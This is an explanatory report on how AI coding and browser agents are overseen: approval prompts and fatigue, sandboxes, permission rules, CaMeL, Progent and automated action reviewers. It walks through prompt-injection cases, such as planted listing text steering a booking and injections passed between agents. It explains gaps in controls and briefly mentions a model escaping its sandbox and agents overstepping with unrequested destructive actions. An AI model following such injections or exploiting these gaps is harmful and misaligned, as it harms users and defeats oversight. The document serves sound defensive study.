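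This spares the user many questions, but the gate now works only when the model recognises that an action needs approval. Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw depended on the model in the same way, although OpenAI reinforced its version with training. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories and found that it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a score of 91% for ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's abilities that summer. OpenAI believes this figure is too low because of flaws in the test. ChatGPT agent did better on the actions that matter most, scoring 100% for payments and for changes to who can open a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

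All of these figures measure whether the model asked, but the protection also depends on whether the user answers sensibly. OpenAI had first run Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and 5 of them were severe or hard to reverse, including an email to the wrong person and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. OpenAI says that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If the model asks 92% of the time, users must catch about 98% of the mistakes put in front of them to achieve that cut (0.90 ÷ 0.92). If they caught half, the cut would be 46%.

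How many mistakes users catch should depend partly on what they see. Claude Code shows the exact command, but the user has to work out what it will do. Operator asked in ordinary English. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to delete all the emails under one label, and the agent replies that it has selected them, is about to delete them, and wants confirmation to proceed. This question is easy to understand, but the model that wrote it also selected the emails. If it had selected the wrong ones by mistake, the question would read the same, and only a user who looked at the list on the screen would notice.

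### Approving a plan and approving a command

Some agents can also present a whole plan for approval before they start. For the old branches, the plan might again be to delete every one that nobody has changed for three months, from both the laptop and the server. A user who meant only the laptop can then object to including the server. If she approves each command separately instead, she sees the server deletion only after a run of harmless prompts, as a line of code listing twelve branch names.

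In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. In March it had reported that users approved 93% of permission requests, so the rejection rate apparently fell from 7% to 3% in five months. Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex, and the higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that they still scrutinise other things.

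Neither number shows this by itself. Most commands are harmless, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous and she refused only that one, her approval rate would be 99.9%, higher than the rate Anthropic finds worrying. The fall from 7% to 3% could mean that newer models propose fewer bad commands. And a user who rejects a plan has often thought of a better way to do the work. The 39% therefore shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, but not how many dangerous plans they would catch.

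Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers a better explanation of the gap. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Instructions from users the model rated as experts led to about twelve actions, compared with five for novices.

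The user has mostly handed individual commands over to the agent but still does part of the planning herself, which suggests that her attention is better used on reviewing plans than on approving each command. But the agent can still depart from an approved plan, and the user learns which twelve branches it considers old only when she sees the command. A scaffold could ask her again whenever a command went beyond the approved plan, but something other than the user would have to judge whether it did.

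### Auto-approval, allow rules and bypass mode

Users who tire of the prompts can turn them off, and experienced users do so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.

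Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but in a different way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the role left to the user, and on its scale these users would have moved from "approver" towards "observer". Some of the shift may be due to the product's default setting, as Anthropic acknowledges. Everyone started with manual approval, so anyone who preferred otherwise had to change the setting at some point. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

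The reasons people interrupt agents further weaken the case for active monitoring. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or "excessive" (17%), followed by users having enough help or wanting to do the next step themselves. Some of the "excessive" agents may have overstepped, but the other interruptions came from people steering the work, which they can do without ever noticing a dangerous command. Users also interrupt only after the agent has started acting. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and deleting a branch takes a moment, so the branch has probably gone by the time an observer reacts.

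Users also weaken the gate without turning it off, by clicking "don't ask again" or by writing permission rules in a settings file. Anthropic's figures for June 2026 show how far this had gone:

| Measure, Claude Code, June 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Rules that allow any shell command | 5% |
| Rules that allow any program in a language such as Python | a further 43% |
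| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system. A Python program can do almost anything a shell command can, so Anthropic treats the rules in the second and third rows as practically equivalent. Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of all users had approved almost everything in advance if the figures cover all users, or about a quarter if they cover only those with a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

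The 62% is harder to interpret because it combines people who once dismissed a single kind of prompt with people who never see a prompt. The last row is clearer and shows that a quarter of interactive sessions had no approval gate from the start.

Some vendors now encourage users to let agents act without asking for approval. AutoGPT's developers advised against continuous mode, but GitHub marks "Enable all permissions" as the recommended choice when a user starts the autopilot mode of Copilot CLI, its command-line agent. With limited permissions, autopilot automatically denies any request that would need approval, because it works unattended and has nobody to ask, so it may fail to finish the task.

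Nearly all of these figures come from one company's records of its own product. Anthropic also cites outside research. Sarkar (2025) found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code an agent has written, which is consistent with growing trust, although accepting finished code is a different decision from allowing a command. Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners and found that the agents businesses deploy tend to be simple and supervised by people. Their survey covers how companies set up their agents, so it can't show how closely the supervisors review the agents' actions.

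### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Approval rates don't show whether users are paying attention, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. To find out, a researcher has to show people a command known to be dangerous and record what they do. Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026, in its announcement that it was making the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code.

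Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study and worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the approval prompt for one ordinary command displayed a clearly dangerous command instead, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the reviewer.

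The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The other entries in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

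The second column helps assess a common suggestion, keeping the person as well as the reviewer. If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, about 5%, and nearly three times that share of the commands it caught. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands which get past the model tend to be hard for people to catch too.

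Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence for approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, but the company doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who click fast may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which could explain some of the drop.

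Even early on, when testers had seen few prompts and had little time to grow tired of them, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't explain most of those approvals. The testers may have already had the habit of clicking yes, failed to understand what the commands would do, or seen nothing worth protecting in a test environment.

The last possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. Testers have no colleagues whose work might vanish and may be paid to get through the session, while a developer in her own project has more to lose and knows which files matter. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task, so they should have been easier to notice than an overeager command that looks like the next sensible step. It's difficult to say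 how these effects balance out.

Sampling error matters much less, since with 1,053 testers the margin is about two percentage points either way. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so readers also need to consider the reviewer's false positive rate on ordinary work. The company that designed the study was also about to change its default, which gave it a reason to prefer that the reviewer outperform the people.

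Even so, the reviewer probably catches more of these commands than people do. If developers with real code at stake caught four times as many as the testers did, they would catch about 54%, still far below the reviewer's rate. The testers' 13.6% rate is less certain than this ranking, and it describes an average user. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

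Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer. These users had something to lose, which answers the main objection to the experiment. But they chose their own mode, and careful people may have chosen differently from careless ones. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would shift if the safety systems flagged one mode more readily than the other.

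### Fewer gates, better chosen

In February 2026 Anthropic advised policymakers not to require a person's approval for every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but its evidence supports the advice. The evidence doesn't rule out requiring approval for some actions. Shavit and colleagues had recommended approval only for decisions too important to get wrong, and the prompt for every shell command was a much cruder version of their idea.

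*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described three kinds of confirmation for the agent built into Google's browser. The agent needs the user's permission before it opens sensitive sites, such as banks and pages with medical information, which ordinary code identifies by checking each address against a list. It also needs permission before Chrome signs in to a site with a saved password, which the model never sees directly. Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential step, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask for permission or hand the step to the user.

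The hedge "will try to" is warranted because recognising a consequential step on an unfamiliar page depends on a model's judgement, and Parker says that Google is still working on the edge cases. A list of sites works the same way every time, but it misses any site that isn't on it. Between confirmations, the user can follow a log of the agent's steps and pause the task or take it over.

Asking for approval only before irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls made through its public API, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A typical Claude Code session has about four instructions with ten actions each. If the same share applied there, a developer would be asked about one action in 125, or roughly once every three sessions. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because it combines data from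 two different groups of users and relies on a model's judgement of what can't be undone.

Asking rarely probably isn't enough on its own, given how many dangerous commands the testers approved early in their sessions. The browser agents have two further advantages. They ask about things most people can judge, such as whether to pay a particular shop a particular amount, and at some gates the user has to complete the step herself, so a reflexive click achieves nothing. Operator handed over the browser when a site required a password or card details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, and Chrome's agent may ask the user to complete a payment herself. On email and other sensitive sites, Operator also had a "watch mode", which paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent still lists confirmations and watch mode among its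 safeguards. Watch mode can ensure that the user is present, but not that she is paying attention.

This makes a good case for selective gates, but the evidence is indirect. Parker gives no figures on how often Chrome's users refuse a confirmation or how many mistakes they catch, and OpenAI's tests measure only whether the model asked. An experiment like Anthropic's, with one false payment among a few genuine ones, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

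The design would be harder to use for coding agents. A payment is easy to recognise, and somebody can draw up a list of banks. In a shell, the command that deletes a scratch folder differs from the one that deletes a week's work only in the folder's name, and a short program can hide either behind a single harmless-looking line. Deciding which commands a person should review therefore takes context that a fixed rule doesn't have. Anthropic now has a second model make most of these decisions and brings the person back when the model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The alternative is to limit what commands can reach, so that most can run without approval.

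## 2024 to 2026: limiting what the agent can reach

Suppose a user gives this request to an agent that can read her mail and book travel: "Find Ana's email about the Lisbon conference, book me a flight for up to €300 that gets me there in time, and send Ana the details." The agent has to read one person's messages, search for flights, buy a ticket and write to one address. It doesn't need the rest of her inbox or the tool that deletes messages. If the scaffold withholds everything the task doesn't require, the agent can work with few approval prompts, and a mistake or a prompt injection can do only what the remaining tools allow.

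Security engineers call limiting an agent's access to what its task requires least privilege. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) defines the principle as giving each part of a system "the minimum privilege necessary to complete its stated function". It is much older than language models, but agents rarely follow it. According to *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents by default have full access to all their tools and data, and can call any tool at any time.

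An ordinary program does much the same things every time it runs, so its developer can list the access it needs. An agent's needs change with each request, and can change again partway through a task, for example if Ana's email contains a request to send the details to somebody else. The person making the request may also know nothing about security. Models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

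### When two permission rules match

Permission rules are the simplest way to narrow an agent's access, and their effect often depends on which rule the scaffold checks first. Claude Code always checks deny rules first, according to Anthropic, so a company that blocks every command for its cloud provider can't add an exception for one harmless command that lists files. It has to replace the broad deny rule with several narrower ones.

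According to OpenAI, Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule, which gives the same result. Docker, best known for software that runs programs in isolated containers, documents a different order for its agents, which check refusals first, then permissions, then requests for approval. Suppose a user allows all Git commands but wants to approve each push, the command that uploads work to the server. Claude Code and Codex would ask her before a push. Docker's scaffold would find the general permission first and run the push without asking. If she copied her rules from Claude Code or Codex to Docker, she could lose the approval gate without noticing.

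In Claude Code, refusal rules apply in every mode, including bypass mode, and administrators can set ones that developers can't override. This makes them the firmest permission rules, but they can still miss a command written in another form. For a more thorough check, Anthropic suggests a hook, which is a user-supplied program that inspects the full command before it runs.

A rule can also cover only one of several routes to the same data. The University of Vermont points out in its guidance on Claude Code that the agent can open files with its built-in tools or through shell commands, and that a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. A user who blocks the file-reading tool from opening her saved passwords may still leave them readable by any program the agent starts.

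### Sandbox modes and approval policies in Codex

A sandbox closes that gap for shell commands because the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every program the commands start. Slides from UT Austin sum up the difference between a sandbox and an approval policy as two questions: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval policy.

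Codex's sandbox setting has three common modes. In read-only mode, Codex can look at files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files in the project folder and run routine commands there. Full access removes the limits on files and the network. The approval policy also has three common values: Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, or never asks.

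The combinations behave very differently when the agent tries to delete old branches from the server, assuming that the sandbox keeps the network closed:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Ask at the boundary | Codex asks, as it would before an edit |
| Workspace-write | Ask at the boundary | Codex asks before it runs the command outside the sandbox |
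| Workspace-write | Never ask | The command fails |
| Full access | Never ask | The command runs |

The user gets an afternoon without prompts in both of the last two rows, but the branches survive in only one. A user who is tired of approving commands can therefore turn off the prompts and keep the boundary, though Codex won't be able to finish some tasks.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files the agent is allowed to change. In workspace-write mode, Codex can overwrite unsaved work in the project folder without asking for approval, and OpenAI confirms that its automated reviewer doesn't check actions the sandbox already allows. Sandbox software can also have gaps, and a long-running OpenAI model got out of its sandbox in 2026.

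*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company configures Codex for its own staff. Administrators permit only the read-only and workspace-write modes, so an employee can't select full access. Codex can connect to expected internet addresses, can't connect to blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example blocks a site where anyone can post text, which would be an easy place to leak code. It also lets Codex write anywhere in the folder where a developer keeps her projects. This saves her from adding each project separately, but an agent working on one project can then damage the others.

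### Why "always allow python" allows everything

A developer who keeps approving the same kind of command will be tempted to write a rule that allows it automatically. If the rule covers one exact command, such as the one that runs her project's tests, she knows roughly what the agent will run. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run almost anything, because the scaffold checks only the first word and the rest of the command can supply any program.

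The same applies to the other languages on her machine and to commands that run a project's own scripts. Users often write these broad rules, as Anthropic's figures for June 2026 showed. Refusal rules don't fix the problem, because a rule that refuses the delete command doesn't match a Python program that deletes files.

A broad "allow" rule is more dangerous in Codex, because it lets commands run outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt. So the rules OpenAI has published for its own staff are narrow. One allows two commands that only view or list proposed code changes, and another allows three that read the state of its servers.

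Broad permission rules would also have undermined Claude Code's auto mode, because the scaffold applies these rules before it consults the reviewer. Under an "always allow python" rule, the reviewer would never check a Python command. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code therefore drops rules that effectively allow any code to run when a session enters auto mode. These include rules that allow every shell command, every program in a language such as Python, or every package-manager script. A narrow rule that allows only the test command stays in force. Claude Code restores the dropped rules when the user leaves auto mode, so Python programs allowed by such a rule again run without a prompt or a review.

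Anthropic acknowledges that even the narrow rules that stay may let through a destructive option their author didn't anticipate, without the reviewer seeing it. An optional setting suspends all the shell permissions, so nearly every shell command has to wait for the reviewer's decision. Anthropic leaves this setting off by default, which reduces delays but means the reviewer checks fewer commands.

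### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The agent booking the Lisbon trip needs its mail and booking tools, but it also has to read text that strangers can write, such as a flight listing, which may contain a prompt injection. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern as a remedy. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an injection can't make it send or buy anything.

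Under this pattern, an injection can't add a step to the plan, but it can still corrupt the information a step uses. If the plan is to find Ana's address in her message and write to it, planted text could make the quarantined model return a stranger's address. The agent would then follow its plan exactly and send the details to the wrong person.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed this in 2025 with CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on their system, describes its parts. On the Lisbon trip they would work like this:

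1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds Ana's message, gets the conference date from it, searches for flights, books one and writes to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model never sees the results.
3. When the program needs a fact from a message or listing, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it.
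4. The interpreter tags each stored value with its source and with the people who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. A policy can refuse to send mail to an address that came from the text of a message.

The last step blocks the stranger's address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also uses this case to explain the system. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years and that CaMeL finally broke the trend.

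### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks with prompt injections planted in what the tools return. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's published results for two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini at its high setting:

| Area | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, o4-mini | Successful attacks |
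|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% | 0 of 144 with Gemini, 1 of 144 with o4-mini |
| Mail, calendar and files | 53.8% | 81.4% | 0 of 574 with each |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 48.6% | 68.6% | 0 of 105 with each |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% | 0 of 140 with each |

One attack succeeded in 1,926 trials. Task completion varied far more, and with Gemini the system completed almost none of the travel tasks. Gemini was capable of most of them, since a different enforcement system in the same comparison completed 64% with the same model and also stopped every attack.

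Other researchers have measured lower completion rates for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted copy of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its security policies on, and attributes this to policies so strict that they made many tasks impossible. Both papers present rivals to CaMeL, and the adaptation may have lowered its completion rate in *SecureClaw*, but developers should probably not expect completion rates as high as those in the best column of the table above.

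Strict policies are only part of the reason CaMeL lowers task success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL with no policies on a benchmark of professional tasks, and success still fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The privileged model has to write its whole program before it sees any tool results, so it can't adapt to them. It also needs a description of each tool's output in advance, which the researchers had to add. Planning ahead this way seems to get easier as models improve, since the loss was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

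Better models also have less security to gain from CaMeL, at least on benchmarks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the same five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. They caution that the zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a larger contest with 272,000 attacks, in which all 13 leading models complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the lowest rate, an attacker who sent one message to each of 1,000 agents would succeed about five times.

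Dividing work among agents exposed another weakness. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent passed job applicants' details from a database agent to a messaging agent. All three ran CaMeL. The coordinator treated the database text as untrusted but put it into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. As a result, an injection in the database made the messaging agent send the details to an outsider as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any such system with more than one agent and at least one source of untrusted text.

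The fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the two channels. The fix lowered task success on the professional benchmark by about 3 further points.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way. A fixed plan can determine that the agent will click a button, but a model still has to find the button on a page that someone else wrote. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to these agents. The adapted version used about 1.88 times the usual amount of model text, and two attacks that used misleading screen content still succeeded.

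### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design for the agent in its Chrome browser draws partly on the dual-model pattern and CaMeL, but is looser because the planning model still reads web pages. To limit the damage if a page misleads that model, Google restricts which sites the agent can use. Parker calls this mechanism Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly one website, as the browser identifies it.

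For each task, Chrome's design keeps a list of read-only origins, whose pages the agent can read, and a list of read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. On the Lisbon trip, the conference website might be read-only and the airline's site read-writable. The user's bank would be on neither list, so a misleading page on the airline's site couldn't make the agent open her account, even if she was logged in. The browser also withholds embedded content, such as an advertisement, if its origin isn't on either list. The lists are meant to ensure that data from a limited set of sites can flow only to the writable ones.

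When the agent proposes a new site, a gating function checks whether it is relevant to the task. This check is made by a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a reviewer model, without seeing the content of web pages. The browser enforces the list mechanically, but a model judges which sites go on it. A separate fixed check lets the planner generate only known public web addresses, because a made-up address can carry private data to whoever runs the site.

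Google didn't ship the full design at first. Parker wrote in December 2025 that the initial version "just tracks the read-writeable set", because the company wanted to see how the limits affected users' tasks before tuning them. This version limits where the agent can act, but gives less control over what it can read than the full design. In August 2026, Berschadski told business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not distinguish reading from writing. Google has published no figures on how often the gate wrongly admits or excludes a site.

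### Having a model write the rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a model write the rules for each task, since users will not, and that ordinary software enforce them. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the model uses the user's request and the list of tools to write a policy. Each rule allows or forbids a tool depending on its inputs; for example, a rule may allow the agent to send mail only if the recipient is Ana. The scaffold blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

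The policy may have to change as the agent learns more. After a tool call, the model first decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy. An injection could influence this draft, so Progent doesn't trust it. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

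A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, checks the condition. A draft that allows even one new call needs approval, however many other calls it removes. An injection can therefore fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't silently give the agent more power.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and rule-writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of useful tools, which the researchers thought would fool people too.

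Shi and colleagues ran these tests with every expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore measures the quality of the model's rules, not the solver's guarantee. Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which brought attacks down to 2.5% before any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero, but that person was looking for bad rules. People who are just trying to finish their work behave very differently, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

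Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. This is a big improvement on asking for approval of every command, although on AgentDojo the researchers had allowed the harmless reading tools in advance. The low figure also depends on the request making it fairly clear what the task needs. A coding agent that learns its next step from an error message would probably need to expand its permissions more often.

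### The Lisbon trip under its rules

A policy in this style for the Lisbon trip might look as follows:

| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Allow, if the sender is Ana |
| Search for flights | Allow |
| Book a flight | Refuse if the price is over €300 or the destination isn't Lisbon; otherwise ask |
| Send mail | Allow, if Ana is the only recipient |
| Delete mail or change mail settings | Refuse |
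| Anything else | Refuse, because no rule allows it |

Under these rules, the agent can't forward the user's inbox to a stranger, even if text in a flight listing convinces the model to try repeatedly. The agent can read only messages from Ana, and the scaffold sends mail only to her address. The restrictions work for weak and strong models alike, provided the agent has no other route to the mailbox.

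The rules still allow the agent to waste the user's money. Suppose a listing contains text that leads the model to choose a €295 flight over an equally good one for €120. The booking satisfies every rule. The approval prompt shows the user a flight to Lisbon within her budget and doesn't mention the cheaper one, so she has little reason to refuse. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop this kind of manipulation, because the harmful action is one the task requires.

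The rules also break a legitimate version of the task. Ana's message might say, "My colleague Ben is arranging the airport pickup, so please send your flight details to him", followed by Ben's address. The scaffold would block the agent's message to Ben because, as in an attack, an incoming message asks for information to be sent to an unfamiliar address. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports the same problem in a system similar to CaMeL. Turning on the system's policies cut completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. The paper observes that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit" and suggests asking the user to confirm such cases. Here the user would decide whether to send Ben her flight details, which is easier than judging a shell command.

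CaMeL would have more trouble if the user had written, "Do what Ana asks in her email," because it has to fix the possible steps before anything reads the email that contains them. Progent can handle the request by expanding its policy after the agent reads the email, but then the user has to judge each expansion.

### Upkeep, and actions that nobody wanted

The main advantage of these limits is that they don't depend on a model's judgement when the action happens, which also makes them easier to test. A researcher can assume that an attack has already manipulated the model and submit the forbidden tool call directly, whereas measuring how often a reviewer fails requires a large collection of realistic dangerous actions. *Bounded Agents* tested its enforcement this way on 609 combinations of task and attack. In a separate test of ordinary use, the enforcement lowered task success by 8.6 percentage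 points, so even systems much less restrictive than CaMeL prevent some legitimate work.

Somebody also has to maintain the rules. A company that adopts a new cloud service has to allow its address in the network rules, and a new tool needs rules for its inputs. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network limits block Codex or trigger a prompt, and where the settings need tuning. A large company can assign people to this work, but an individual is more likely to loosen a rule after repeated interruptions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* reminds users that a single asterisk in the list of allowed sites opens nearly the whole public internet. Automatically written policies reduce the maintenance, but they again rely on a model's judgement, in this case about what the task needs.

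Rules work best for blocking a kind of action the agent never needs. The travel agent never needs to delete mail, so a rule against it doesn't get in the user's way and needs no upkeep. Rules are least effective for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, such as deleting branches from the server, because only a check that takes the user's request into account can distinguish wanted deletions from unwanted ones.

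## December 2025 to autumn 2026: a second model reviews each action

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a reviewer that compares proposed actions with the user's request. The companies made different choices about what their reviewers can read and which actions reach them, and those choices explain many of the reviewers' mistakes.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

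In December 2025 Parker described the User Alignment Critic, a model that checks each step of Chrome's agent without reading the web pages that can mislead its planner. If a user asks for a T-shirt, it works like this:

1. The planning model reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the cart.
2. Chrome gives the Critic only metadata about the action, with no unfiltered content from the page.
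3. The Critic decides whether the action serves the goal the user stated, and approves or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the planning model receives feedback and makes a new plan. If it fails repeatedly, it can return control to the user.

An injection on the page can't reach the Critic directly. Parker grants that the Critic has less context, but argues that it has a simpler job. The missing context would matter on the Lisbon trip, where planted text steered the agent towards a €295 flight. Buying that flight serves the user's goal, and the €120 alternative appears only on a page the Critic can't read, so the Critic would probably approve the purchase. Chrome also scans every page the agent sees for injections and blocks actions based on any it detects. Google has published no error rates for the Critic or the scanner.

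### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers, as The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported. In November, the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the starting mode on every plan, with a few exceptions.

Anthropic describes the path of a tool call in auto mode as follows:

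1. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do calls that match one of the user's narrow permission rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, tools from other suppliers and file changes outside the project.
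4. The reviewer, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It answers with a single token (a word or piece of a word) that means block or allow. Its prompt tells it to err on the side of blocking.
5. If this fast filter allows the call, the scaffold runs it. If not, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it gives the final verdict.
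6. When the verdict is "block", the scaffold returns the refusal and the reason to the agent.

The command that deletes twelve branches from the server would reach step 3. The reviewer's prompt instructs it to judge a command by its actual effect, however the agent has wrapped it, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user authorises it. Under these instructions, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order.

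The prompt also contains more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on unfamiliar code or services, or bypass the checks on shared systems. A few exceptions allow routine work, such as installing software packages the project already lists. By default the reviewer treats only the project's own repository as trusted, and a company can add its other servers and services.

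### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 to handle Codex's requests to go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and a model replaces the person who decides on exceptions:

1. When Codex needs more access, for example to reach the network or write to another folder, it requests approval.
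2. The scaffold sends the request to a separate Codex agent, with a compact transcript of the conversation.
3. That agent considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely damage. It can look up missing facts, although it rarely does, and it can't change anything while it looks.
4. It approves or denies the request and gives its reasons.

The branch deletion would reach this reviewer because it needs the network. The reviewer could approve it, since OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allows approval of even high-risk actions if the user has authorised them clearly enough. At launch, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, reported that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user meant.

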